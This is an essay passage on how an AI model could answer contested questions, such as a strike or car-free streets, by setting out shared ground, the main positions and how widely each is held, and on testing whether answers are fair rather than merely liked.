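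An assistant that always looked for common ground could contribute to this. Asked about a strike, it might say that workers and managers both want the company to succeed. That may be true, but the strike is about how to divide the company's income, and one side may gain at the other's expense. Hall makes a related point to Harrison, that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

Part of the reply is that people can accept the same answer without accepting the same policy. The Berkeley study's balanced answers presented both sides' arguments without recommending a compromise. Tessler and colleagues likewise say that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The Berkeley researchers see a place for AI systems that argue for a cause, not just neutral ones, provided people on all sides also have some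 systems they trust.

Developers can also show the disagreement alongside the common ground. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Polis can show where its opinion groups divide as well as where they agree. A method from Fish and colleagues selects several statements that represent people's opinions in proportion to how many hold them.

An assistant could use both ideas when a resident asks about car-free streets. It could begin with what all sides accept, such as keeping access for ambulances and people with limited mobility. Then it could set out the three main positions, say roughly how many residents hold each, and explain what they disagree about.

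Cross-group approval would still be useful here if the developer asked supporters of each position whether the answer describes their view fairly, rather than whether they like it. Some evidence suggests that people can separate these questions. In the Berkeley study, when an answer presented both sides instead of only their own, people's agreement that it was fair fell by no more than 2% on average, much less than their approval did. On issues where the sides share very little, the assistant could leave out the common ground and describe the dispute.
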